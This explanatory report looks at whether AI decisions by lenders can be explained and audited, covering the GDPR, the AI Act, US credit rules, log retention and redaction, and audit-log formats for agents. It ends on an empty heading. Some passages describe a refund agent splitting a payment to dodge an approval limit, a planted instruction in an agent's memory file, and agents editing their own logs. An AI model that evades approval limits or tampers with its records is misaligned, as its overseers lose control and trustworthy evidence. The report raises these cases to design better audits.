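# Can every AI decision in an organisation be explained and audited, and at what cost?

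## What it means to explain and to audit an AI decision

Organisations now use AI systems to refuse loans, block card payments, settle complaints and pay refunds. Here, a decision means any output or action of an AI system that changes what happens to a person, an account or another system. Explaining a decision means saying why the system produced that output and not another. Auditing it means using evidence to establish afterwards what the system did and whether the rules permitted it. The two tasks draw on different material, and an organisation can do either one well while failing at the other.

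Business writers tend to ask for explanation and audit together. In TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box*, the chief information officer of the software company Globant wants AI agents to leave a "transparent, reproducible record of every material action". The record should cover the data they accessed, the tools they used, the decisions they made and the rationale, so that leaders can show it to auditors, regulators and boards. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), which a marketing director at the market research firm wrote for heads of security, describes thousands of autonomous actions a day, each traceable to a decision that a human can defend, but adds that the record of what happened often does not exist.

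Bankers' answers suggest that practice is well behind the demand. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft. In the survey, 76% expect AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031, but 18% have fully working governance for this today. The survey also found that 63% would accept a black box, a model whose decision-making they can barely see, if it performed better than one they could explain. SAS and Microsoft sell software for closing this gap, so the survey's estimate of its size warrants some caution.

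### Four questions

Globant asks for several things in one sentence. A "record" shows what happened, and auditors and regulators will read it to find out whether that was allowed. A decision is "reproducible" if the same case would come out the same way again, and the "rationale" is the reason it came out as it did.

A hypothetical but ordinary lender illustrates how different these questions are. It uses a scoring model for credit applications and an agent to settle refund disputes. A scoring model turns a fixed list of facts about a case into a number. An agent is a language model (an AI that reads and writes text) that works through a task in steps and acts by calling software tools. Each request to a tool, such as a database query or a payment, is a tool call. A run is one agent's work on one task, from first instruction to last action.

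| | The scoring model refuses a loan | The agent pays a refund |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Which facts went in, which version of the model ran, what score came out | Which files the agent read, which tools it called and in what order, how much it paid |
| Was it allowed? | Whether the lender may use those facts and that pass mark | Whether the sum was within the agent's limit and, if not, who approved it |
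| Would it happen again? | Whether the same facts give the same score | Whether a second run on the same dispute ends in the same payment |
| Why? | Which facts pulled the score below the pass mark | What led the agent to pay and not to decline |

The lender's agent makes 10,000 runs a day of 20 steps each, or 200,000 steps a day and 73 million a year. Most of those steps, such as looking up a delivery date, affect nobody directly and so are not decisions, unlike the payment at the end. But an auditor who doubts the payment will want to see the delivery date the agent read, so auditing every decision means recording nearly every step, although one explanation per run might be enough to explain the decisions.

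*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents of this kind already running at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. They handle matters such as late cards, credit limits and debt. According to the paper, customer-support agents typically have 5 to 15 tools. Twenty steps without a human is long by the standards of late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of the deployed agents in its survey took fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene.

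### Accountability, auditability and auditing

The first two questions are an auditor's, and Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give them a precise vocabulary. Their example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company now has to find out what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. (Responsibility goes most naturally with the question of permission, since approvals and delegated powers bear on both.)

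The goal of auditing is accountability, which means that somebody can determine whether the system complied and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditing involves reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and tracing who was responsible. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to do this. A company with excellent auditors can still lack accountability if its system does not leave that evidence.

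The evidence is mainly in the record, the stored account of a run's inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and versions. Nian and colleagues set five conditions that the evidence must meet, and one of their results explains why the volume of logging alone is not enough. Checking a rule against a record can end in "complied", "violated" or "undecidable". If a field is missing, every check that depends on it is undecidable. Suppose the lender requires a manager's approval for refunds above £200, but its record has no field for approvals. Then nobody can tell from the record whether any large refund broke the rule, even if the lender has kept every other detail of all 73 million steps.

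### A record without a reason, and a reason without a record

Take an applicant who earns £30,000, has debts equal to 40% of that income, and has just had a loan refused. Suppose first that the lender's scoring model is a simple formula:

score = 400 + 4 × (income in £ thousands) − 2 × (debt as % of income)

The lender approves applicants who score 500 or more. This applicant scores 400 + 120 − 80 = 440, so the loan is refused. Anyone who has the record and the formula can give a reason for the refusal. At the same debt ratio, an income of £45,000 would have raised the score to 500, which is enough for approval.

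Suppose the lender used a more typical modern model, like the fraud detector described in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026). That detector takes in 87 facts about each transaction and adds up the results of 250 decision trees, each a chain of up to six yes-or-no tests. The lender could store all the inputs, the model version and the score, and could run the case again and get the same score. But the record would contain up to 1,500 tests for one applicant, and people can follow only about seven rules at once, according to work cited in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025). The lender could therefore reproduce the decision but could not tell the applicant why it was made.

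An organisation may also be able to explain a decision but not audit it. Suppose the lender finds, by a sound method, that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for approval, but it keeps applications in a database table that staff can overwrite. The applicant replies that she declared £46,000. The explanation is correct about how the model treats incomes, but it doesn't help in this dispute because the lender cannot prove which figure the model received.

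An explanation can also be wrong without anyone noticing. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output. If the lender blames income when the decision depended mostly on the applicant's postcode, the letter reads well but is unfaithful. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that misleading explanations can look plausible, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

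Definitions of explainability vary. In the same paper, explainability concerns why a model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how its inner workings produced it. According to the paper, the US standards body NIST reverses the two definitions. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority instead considers how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. Two parties to a contract could therefore both promise "explainable AI" and mean different things.

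Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, thinks the usual meaning of explanation is the wrong target for consumers. He argues that formulas and weights often give a refused borrower nothing to act on, so the lender complies with a transparency rule only on paper. He wants lenders also to justify the decision with reasons that legal and social norms recognise. This usefully separates why a decision was made from whether it was allowed. In one of his examples, the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% of the result in a refusal. That explanation may be faithful to the model and may also be the applicant's best argument in a discrimination claim. But a lender that writes its justification after the fact can pick a respectable reason that had no part in the score, so the justification protects the borrower only if someone has checked it against what the model did.

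### From a score to an answer to a run

A scoring model like the one just described is easier to explain and audit than a language model because its list of inputs is short and fixed, its output is one number, and the same inputs normally give the same output.

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of those connections, which training adjusts whenever the model makes mistakes. The weights hold what the model has learned in general, and after training they stay the same for every customer until someone updates the model. Activations are the numbers that the units compute as a particular text passes through the network, so they differ with every input. A model has a great many of both. GPT-3, an OpenAI model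 from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The network computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one at random, usually favouring the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose a reply about a refund has reached the point where "approve" has a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.3. About three in ten customers with identical facts would then be refused. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give this random draw as the reason a model's output can vary when its input does not. Why a customer was refused is therefore a less straightforward question than it was for the loan, because the answer is partly chance and partly whatever made the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

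Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates these steps token by token, as it does the answer, and experiments are needed to test whether they faithfully explain how it reached that answer.

An agent's run strings many such outputs together. Ordinary software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, carries out each tool call and feeds the result back to the model, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. The scaffolding is also the natural place to keep a record of the run. Nubank, for example, logs the inputs, outputs, delay and errors of every tool call, with sensitive fields masked. Such a log records what the agent did but doesn't include the reasons for it.

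How much needs explaining depends on who chose the steps. Gupta and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows, in which a developer fixes the order of steps in advance and the model at most fills in individual ones. If the lender's developers wrote "check the delivery date, then the refund history", anyone can look up the explanation for that order. When an agent chooses the order itself, that choice has to be explained along with its other outputs. Of the 20 deployed systems that *Measuring Agents in Production* studied closely, 16 followed structured workflows, mainly for control and reliability.

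The lender built its scoring model but rents the language model. For the language model, the lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, and the company that supplies it is the provider. The language model is a hosted model, which means the lender sends text over the provider's interface and gets text back, but never sees the weights or the activations. It therefore cannot obtain explanations that depend on them. This position is common. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

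### Who is asking

The refused applicant wants to know about her own case. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes how people can use the reasons behind a decision to challenge it, or to change something and do better next time. A short counterfactual, such as the income that would have been enough, works well for doing better next time. To challenge the decision, she also needs to know what data the lender used and whom to ask for a human review.

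Staff need reasons they can act on quickly. In the fraud system with the 250 trees, an analyst reviewing a blocked payment wants to see which facts triggered the block to decide whether to override it. The system has 200 milliseconds to produce both the score and the explanation. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) adds that finance professionals must also defend such decisions inside their own institution. A more senior manager cares less about the single refund than about how the agent generally treats disputes and when it goes wrong. Supervisors commonly expect directors to understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them.

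Internal auditors mostly examine the controls. The ICO calls the corresponding type of explanation process-based, because it shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system, whereas an outcome-based explanation clarifies one result. An internal auditor might sample a few hundred of the refund agent's runs and check that each has an approval where the rules require one. This check needs complete records and hardly addresses why the model wrote what it did.

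The sources differ on what regulators want explained. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues group them with developers and validators, who want global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all cases. *Extended Empirical Validation* describes compliance officers and regulators as asking for tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct the reasoning behind any single blocked payment. Both are probably right at different times. A supervisor looks at the model's overall behaviour when deciding whether a bank may use it, and at the individual decision when following up a complaint.

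A court has to rule on a particular decision, using evidence that comes largely from the party defending it. In a case that Górski cites, the EU's Court of Justice recognised that AI can make the reasons for a decision impossible to trace and so deprive people of their right to an effective remedy. To rule on the refused loan, a judge would need the income figure the lender held that day, some assurance that nobody has altered it since, and a reason for the refusal that the law accepts.

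## What the law requires organisations to explain, keep and delete

None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States and Canada requires an organisation to explain every decision its AI systems make. The rules apply to decisions that can seriously affect a person, such as refusing a loan, but not to most others. Record-keeping duties also cover only some systems, and privacy law requires organisations to delete much of what an auditor would want to read.

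### The refused phone contract

The broadest right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

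An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good credit standing, so the explanation contradicted the decision.

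An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then declined to do so, on the ground that the company had provided enough information, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the council before the Administrative Court in Vienna, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

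- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company gave CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's score, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

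The CJEU held instead that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The GDPR does not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm, but a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complicated.

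The Court suggested that a national court could accept an explanation of a credit profile that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the lender from the previous section also serves customers in the EU. If it sent the refused applicant its formula, 400 + 4 × income − 2 × debt, it would probably tell her too little, because she would have to work out how the formula applied to her. It would do better to write that it used only her income and her debts, and that at the same debt ratio an income of £45,000 would have been enough. For a model made of 250 decision trees, the lender would need special methods to find what would have changed the result.

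The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must describe the calculation the company really used, not a simpler one. If the Austrian court confirms that the company's real profile of CK differed from the result it sent her, the company must explain how it reached the real profile and why the two differ. The right to an explanation therefore also depends on records. A lender that has updated its model three times since refusing an applicant can explain what it "actually applied" only if it knows which version it ran and on what data.

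CK also has a right to see the credit profile itself and check that its data are correct. The Court based this on the general right of access to personal data, which is separate from the right to an explanation.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of comparison scores would have done.

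This compromise leaves much of the checking to officials. A legal commentary on the ruling, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), notes that consumers are still not directly entitled to the weights that credit agencies give to different data. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025) suggests that companies have a simple explanation ready, in the hope that nobody will then need the technical details. That may satisfy a customer who only wants to know what to change, but it is less likely to satisfy someone like CK, who has good grounds to think the explanation is false.

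### Which decisions the GDPR covers

The right applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a loan officer weighs the case and decides, the decision is not solely automated. But a company cannot avoid the rule just by splitting the work with another firm. Arthur Cox explains that in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

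CK's case concerned only €10 a month, so the sum at stake need not be large, although the Court did not discuss the lower limit. The GDPR right would probably apply if the lender's agent closed a customer's account, but probably not if it declined to refund a £15 delivery charge.

The GDPR also requires companies to give people general information about the logic of such decisions, even if nobody asks. A lender can write this information once for all applicants and has to prepare an individual explanation only for those who request one.

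### The AI Act's rules on logs and explanations

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems that it classifies as high-risk. These are AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and AI for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. Annex III includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so it covers the lender's scoring model but not the fraud detector with 250 trees.

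Four provisions matter most for explanation and audit. The dates below are for Annex III systems.

| Provision | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
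| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026 |

For Annex I systems, the logging duties start on 2 August 2028, and Article 86 does not apply to them at all.

The lender's refund agent is probably not high-risk, since settling refund disputes is not an Annex III use, but that could change if the lender gave it more to do. A partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft describes the European Commission's draft guidelines in *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026). Under the draft, several AI systems that jointly influence an individual decision count as one system. If the agent summarised applicants' bank statements for the scoring model, the two together could be high-risk. Having a person approve the result would not change that, because the classification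 depends on what the system is for. Systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk can be exempt, and the provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Customers of the refund agent therefore learn that AI handled their dispute, but the disclosure rule does not entitle them to learn why it declined to pay.

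#### What the logs must contain

The Act specifies the purpose of logs in more detail than their contents. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. It sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

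For everything else, organisations must work out for themselves what to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes. A lender might reasonably log each application's inputs, the model version and the score, but it is less clear whether the lender must also log what the loan officer did with the score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody carried out. No ruling supports that reading yet, but the argument is sound for auditing, for the same reason that the lender's refund record needed a field for approvals.

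#### How long to keep them

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, requires deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, so their retention period may be much longer.

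The duty to keep logs covers only those under the deployer's control. A lender that builds a high-risk system on a hosted model must keep what its own software records, but not the logs on the provider's servers. The provider must keep the logs it controls if it provides the high-risk system itself, but a company that only supplies the underlying language model may not have the same duty. To reconstruct a decision, the lender would have to keep its own copy of what it sent and received, or have a contract that gives it access to the provider's logs.

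Six months is also short compared with how long a company may face questions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gives the Commission's AI Office five years to act against infringements by the operators it supervises. These include companies that provide both a general-purpose model and a system built on it. A company that deletes its logs after six months may meet the minimum requirement but have no evidence to defend itself in year three.

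#### Did the right to an explanation move too?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure.

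Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer considers the score and then refuses the loan, the applicant may have no GDPR right to an explanation but could have one under Article 86. The research programme AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. The two rights do overlap considerably, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 86 is most useful when a person makes the decision with an AI system's help, as is common in banks and in recruitment.

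The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's original general starting date, because the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it. The amendment moved the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the logging duties, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case also describes the delay as limited to Chapter III.

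Few people may be able to use Article 86 yet, however. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the part of Chapter III that will not apply until December 2027. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date only if those systems later undergo significant changes in design. A literal reading exempts these operators from Article 86 as well as from the logging rules. A lender could put a scoring model into service in 2026, leave its design unchanged and for years have no duty under the AI Act to explain the resulting decisions. Public authorities have less freedom, because the providers and deployers of systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

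The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right to explanation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. For now, an applicant refused by a fully automated system has a stronger legal basis in the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling than in that right.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

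American law has no equivalent general right, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. This duty predates modern AI and is in some ways stricter than the general right. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can either send the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The duty applies whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision.

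A lender must give its principal reasons. It may not simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling the applicant who scored 440 when the pass mark was 500 that "your score was too low" would therefore break the rule, even though it is true. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

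The American rule requires less detail than the CJEU's suggested explanation. According to the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The lender in the example could write "income" and "level of debt" and leave out the £45,000, so the applicant would learn which factors mattered but not how much they would have to change.

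The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on complex algorithms. In 2022 it took the view that a lender cannot excuse vague or missing reasons on the grounds that its model is too complex for it to understand. In 2023 it added that a lender may not choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if that was not the real reason. The circulars are the bureau's interpretation of the law, and later leadership can withdraw them, but the duty to give specific reasons would remain because it is in the Act and the regulation. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned other matters, including how to prove discrimination.

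Regulation B also requires lenders to keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, about four times the AI Act's minimum. The requirement covers the information used to evaluate the application, whether or not an AI system was involved.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors address AI decisions through guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. The guidance covers how a bank tests, documents and monitors its models. It can make explanations easier to produce, but it doesn't give customers a right to one.

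US banking regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026 that excludes generative and agentic AI. If the lender were an American bank, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not its refund agent, even though the agent is harder to predict and can pay out money. Other laws would still apply to the agent. If the bank let it refuse credit applications, the bank would have to give each applicant specific reasons under Regulation B.

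Canada's scope is wider. Guideline E-23, from the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, takes effect on 1 May 2027, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each and match their documentation and monitoring to that rating. A Canadian bank would have good reason to include both the scoring model and the refund agent in its inventory. The guideline also lets the bank spend more on documenting a model that prices mortgages than on one that sorts incoming mail.

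### The duty to delete

The GDPR does not allow an organisation to keep everything, even though an auditor would ideally like it to. Under data minimisation, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, but it may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for legal claims.

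These principles apply to logs. The refund agent takes about 36 million steps in six months, and many of them involve customers' names, addresses and messages. The chance that an auditor might one day want these records is a weak reason to keep them all indefinitely. The lender could justify keeping more if it separated the records by purpose. It might keep the amount, the approval and the rule that applied until the time limit for legal claims has passed, and delete the full text of the conversation much sooner.

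The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period does not settle the conflict, because data protection law takes precedence over the clause that sets it. An organisation therefore has to justify both its minimum and maximum retention periods. The rules may also change. Kowalski reports that the EU institutions were still considering amendments to the GDPR in August 2026.

One person's right to an explanation can conflict with other people's privacy. The Vienna expert wanted CK to see a year of scores for people who had no part in the dispute, because a single score cannot show whether a company applied its formula consistently. Under the CJEU's solution, an authority or court can examine such data and decide how much to disclose, but only if the company still has them.

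### When a lawsuit stops deletion

A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, in the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from retaining their data.

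OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026. The users whose conversations were in the sample were not parties to the case.

A deployer can therefore rely on a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days only while no court orders otherwise. A contract under which the provider retains nothing reduces the risk, but it leaves the deployer's own log as the only record of what the model received and wrote. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand that log too. The July 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office to order the operators it supervises to retain all the data and documents it considers necessary for assessing compliance.

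### What redaction takes away

Organisations often try to satisfy both demands by keeping the log and removing the sensitive parts. How much this harms an audit depends on what they remove and how. For example, an applicant may insist that she declared an income of £46,000 when the lender says £30,000.

If the lender has blanked out the income field, nobody can settle the dispute from the log. The auditor can see that the model received some figure and returned a score of 440, but not whether the figure was right. Replacing her name with a code interferes much less with the audit. The auditor can still read the income and follow the same customer across several decisions. A separate, more tightly controlled table links the codes to names. The data remain personal data in the lender's hands, because the lender can match the codes back to names.

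A third method is to store a fingerprint of the income in place of the figure. Software combines the income with a secret key and computes a string of characters that would be different for any other income. When the applicant claims £46,000, the lender computes the fingerprint of that figure and compares it with the stored one. A match confirms her claim. Otherwise, the auditor knows only that the model received a different figure. If the software didn't use a secret key, anyone who obtained the log could compute the fingerprints of every whole-pound income up to £200,000 in well under a second and see which one matched.

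None of these methods works as well for an agent, because its inputs are mostly free text. Suppose a customer writes that she missed the refund deadline because she was in hospital, and the agent grants the refund. Software that removes health information from the log will delete the hospital stay. The auditor then sees a late claim and a payment, but not the reason for the exception. Health details, family circumstances and money troubles are the most sensitive parts of such messages, and also the most likely to have affected the outcome.

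Redaction also makes discrimination harder to find. To test whether a model rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than another, a tester must know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity. The GDPR restricts the use of such data. The July 2026 amendment widened an exception that lets organisations process the data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the exception now covers deployers of high-risk systems. Its safeguards, according to Kowalski, include replacing names with codes and deleting the data after use. A lender that has tested its scoring model this way may therefore have to collect the sensitive data again before an auditor can repeat the test.

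## Recording what an agent did

The law leaves most of a log's contents to the organisation, so the lender has to decide what its refund agent should record. In one run, a customer asks for a £240 refund on a desk that never arrived, and the lender's rules require a manager to approve refunds above £200.

### One refund, event by event

At the start of a run, the model reads the customer's message, the lender's standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and any notes saved from earlier runs. The record needs all of that text or a way to retrieve it, plus the time, a code for the customer, and the versions of the agent and the model. The saved notes are easy to forget. In OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, Nian and colleagues found an add-on that instructed the agent to edit the file holding its long-term memory. A sentence planted in such a file could affect refunds weeks later,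 and a log of only the customers' messages would not show it.

The agent then retrieves two documents, the refund policy and the courier's delivery record. The lender needs to log the search query and the identifier and version of each document. Without the version, an auditor who opens the policy in March may read rules that the lender wrote after it paid the refund in January.

Next the agent calls the payment tool. The record needs the tool's name and the arguments, which are the values the agent sent. Here they are £240, the customer's account and the order number. The tool rejects the call because no manager has approved the payment. For each result, the record needs the response, the time and the reason for any error.

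The agent tries again and this time asks for approval. The entry for a retry should link to the first attempt and show what changed. If the agent had instead split the refund into two payments of £120, each under the limit, a log of only successful calls would show two routine refunds but not the refusal before them.

When a manager approves the request, the record must include the manager's identity, the time and the exact payment approved, since a bare "yes" could refer to any payment. The last event is the payment, recorded with its amount, account, time, bank reference and a link to the approval. The link lets an auditor check that the manager approved £240 to this account before the money left.

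### What the standard formats cover

The lender can take names for some of these fields from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that gives software a common vocabulary for reporting what it is doing. Its conventions for generative AI cover calling a model, retrieving documents and running a tool, but they are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

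*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format meant for auditors. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an IETF standard. The format stores most content as a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the content, like the fingerprint of the applicant's income in the previous section.

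| Event | What the record needs | OpenTelemetry | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Full text, customer code, agent and model versions | Agent and model versions; text only if switched on | Agent version; model optional; hash of the text |
| Retrieved documents | Query, document identifiers and versions | Data source; query and identifiers only if switched on | No event of its own; a tool call can cover it |
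| Tool call | Tool, amount, account, order number | Tool name; arguments only if switched on | Tool name; hash of the arguments |
| Result | Response, time, reason for any error | Error type; response only if switched on | Outcome, such as "denied"; hash of the response |
| Retry | Link to the first attempt, what changed | No field | No field |
| Human approval | Approver, time, exact payment approved | No field | Events for handing a case to a person and fields for an override, but none for plain approval |
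| Payment | Amount, account, time, reference, link to approval | As for any tool call | As for any tool call, plus a link to the entry that authorised it |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to capture instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. A lender that keeps the default settings will know that a payment tool ran at 14:02, but not how much it paid or to whom. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, under tighter access controls, and keeping only a reference to it in the log.

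The log can also record the model the software requested and the model that responded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a field for each. A lender may request "gpt-4" and get an answer from "gpt-4-0613", and an auditor needs the longer name.

The missing approval field is harder to fix with a setting. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has dozens of fields, including one for the number of tokens the model read from a cache, but none for a person's approval or the authority behind an action. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary by the software company TinyFish, attributes this to the list being written for developers looking for bugs, who want to know what ran, rather than auditors, who want to know who permitted it. The lender can add its own approval field, but another company's audit software will not recognise it.

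Sharif's format has a different weakness. It forbids raw inputs and outputs in the trail, so the figure of £240 appears only in hashed form, and nobody can check a rule about refunds above £200 from the trail alone. The lender must keep the raw data in a separate system, linked by record number, and the auditor needs both. The hashes also protect short values less well than the draft suggests. They use no secret key, so someone who knows the account and order number can guess the amount, as with the applicant's income.

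Sharif's first version, from March 2026, works through the example of a £500 payment. The agent starts up, runs a sanctions check that returns "clear" and decides to approve the payment, all within 310 milliseconds. The entry for that decision records the version of the payment policy, the number of alternatives considered (two) and a confidence of 0.97. The policy version is good evidence because an auditor can look the policy up, while the confidence figure is much weaker because the agent reported it about its own decision.

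### Before or after the payment

The August 2026 version of the draft adds a field that shows whether the software wrote an entry before, during or after the action. If the lender's software logs a payment only afterwards, the entry cannot prove that any check took place first. If the software crashed between making the payment and logging it, the log would have no record of the payment. If the software writes the entry beforehand, the same crash leaves a record of an authorised payment with no outcome, so staff know to look for one.

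For high-risk systems under the AI Act, Sharif would require an entry before every payment and another after it. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but two entries per payment are cheap, and this is the part of the draft that the lender has most reason to copy. (The draft still gives the Act's logging duty its original date of August 2026.)

An agent that can run commands on the machine holding the log may be able to edit the log. Sharif therefore recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway that every tool call must pass through, record the actions of all but the least trusted classes of agent. In another draft, IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs the entries with a key that the agent does not control.

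That stops the agent from forging its audit trail, but the lender still could. Emirdag (*SCITT AI Agent Execution*, 2026) objects that operators can alter the logs they control, and wants someone independent to hold the evidence. This is probably excessive for a £240 refund, but it makes more sense where the lender expects to defend its decisions in court against people who have no reason to trust its database.

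### Five conditions for an audit

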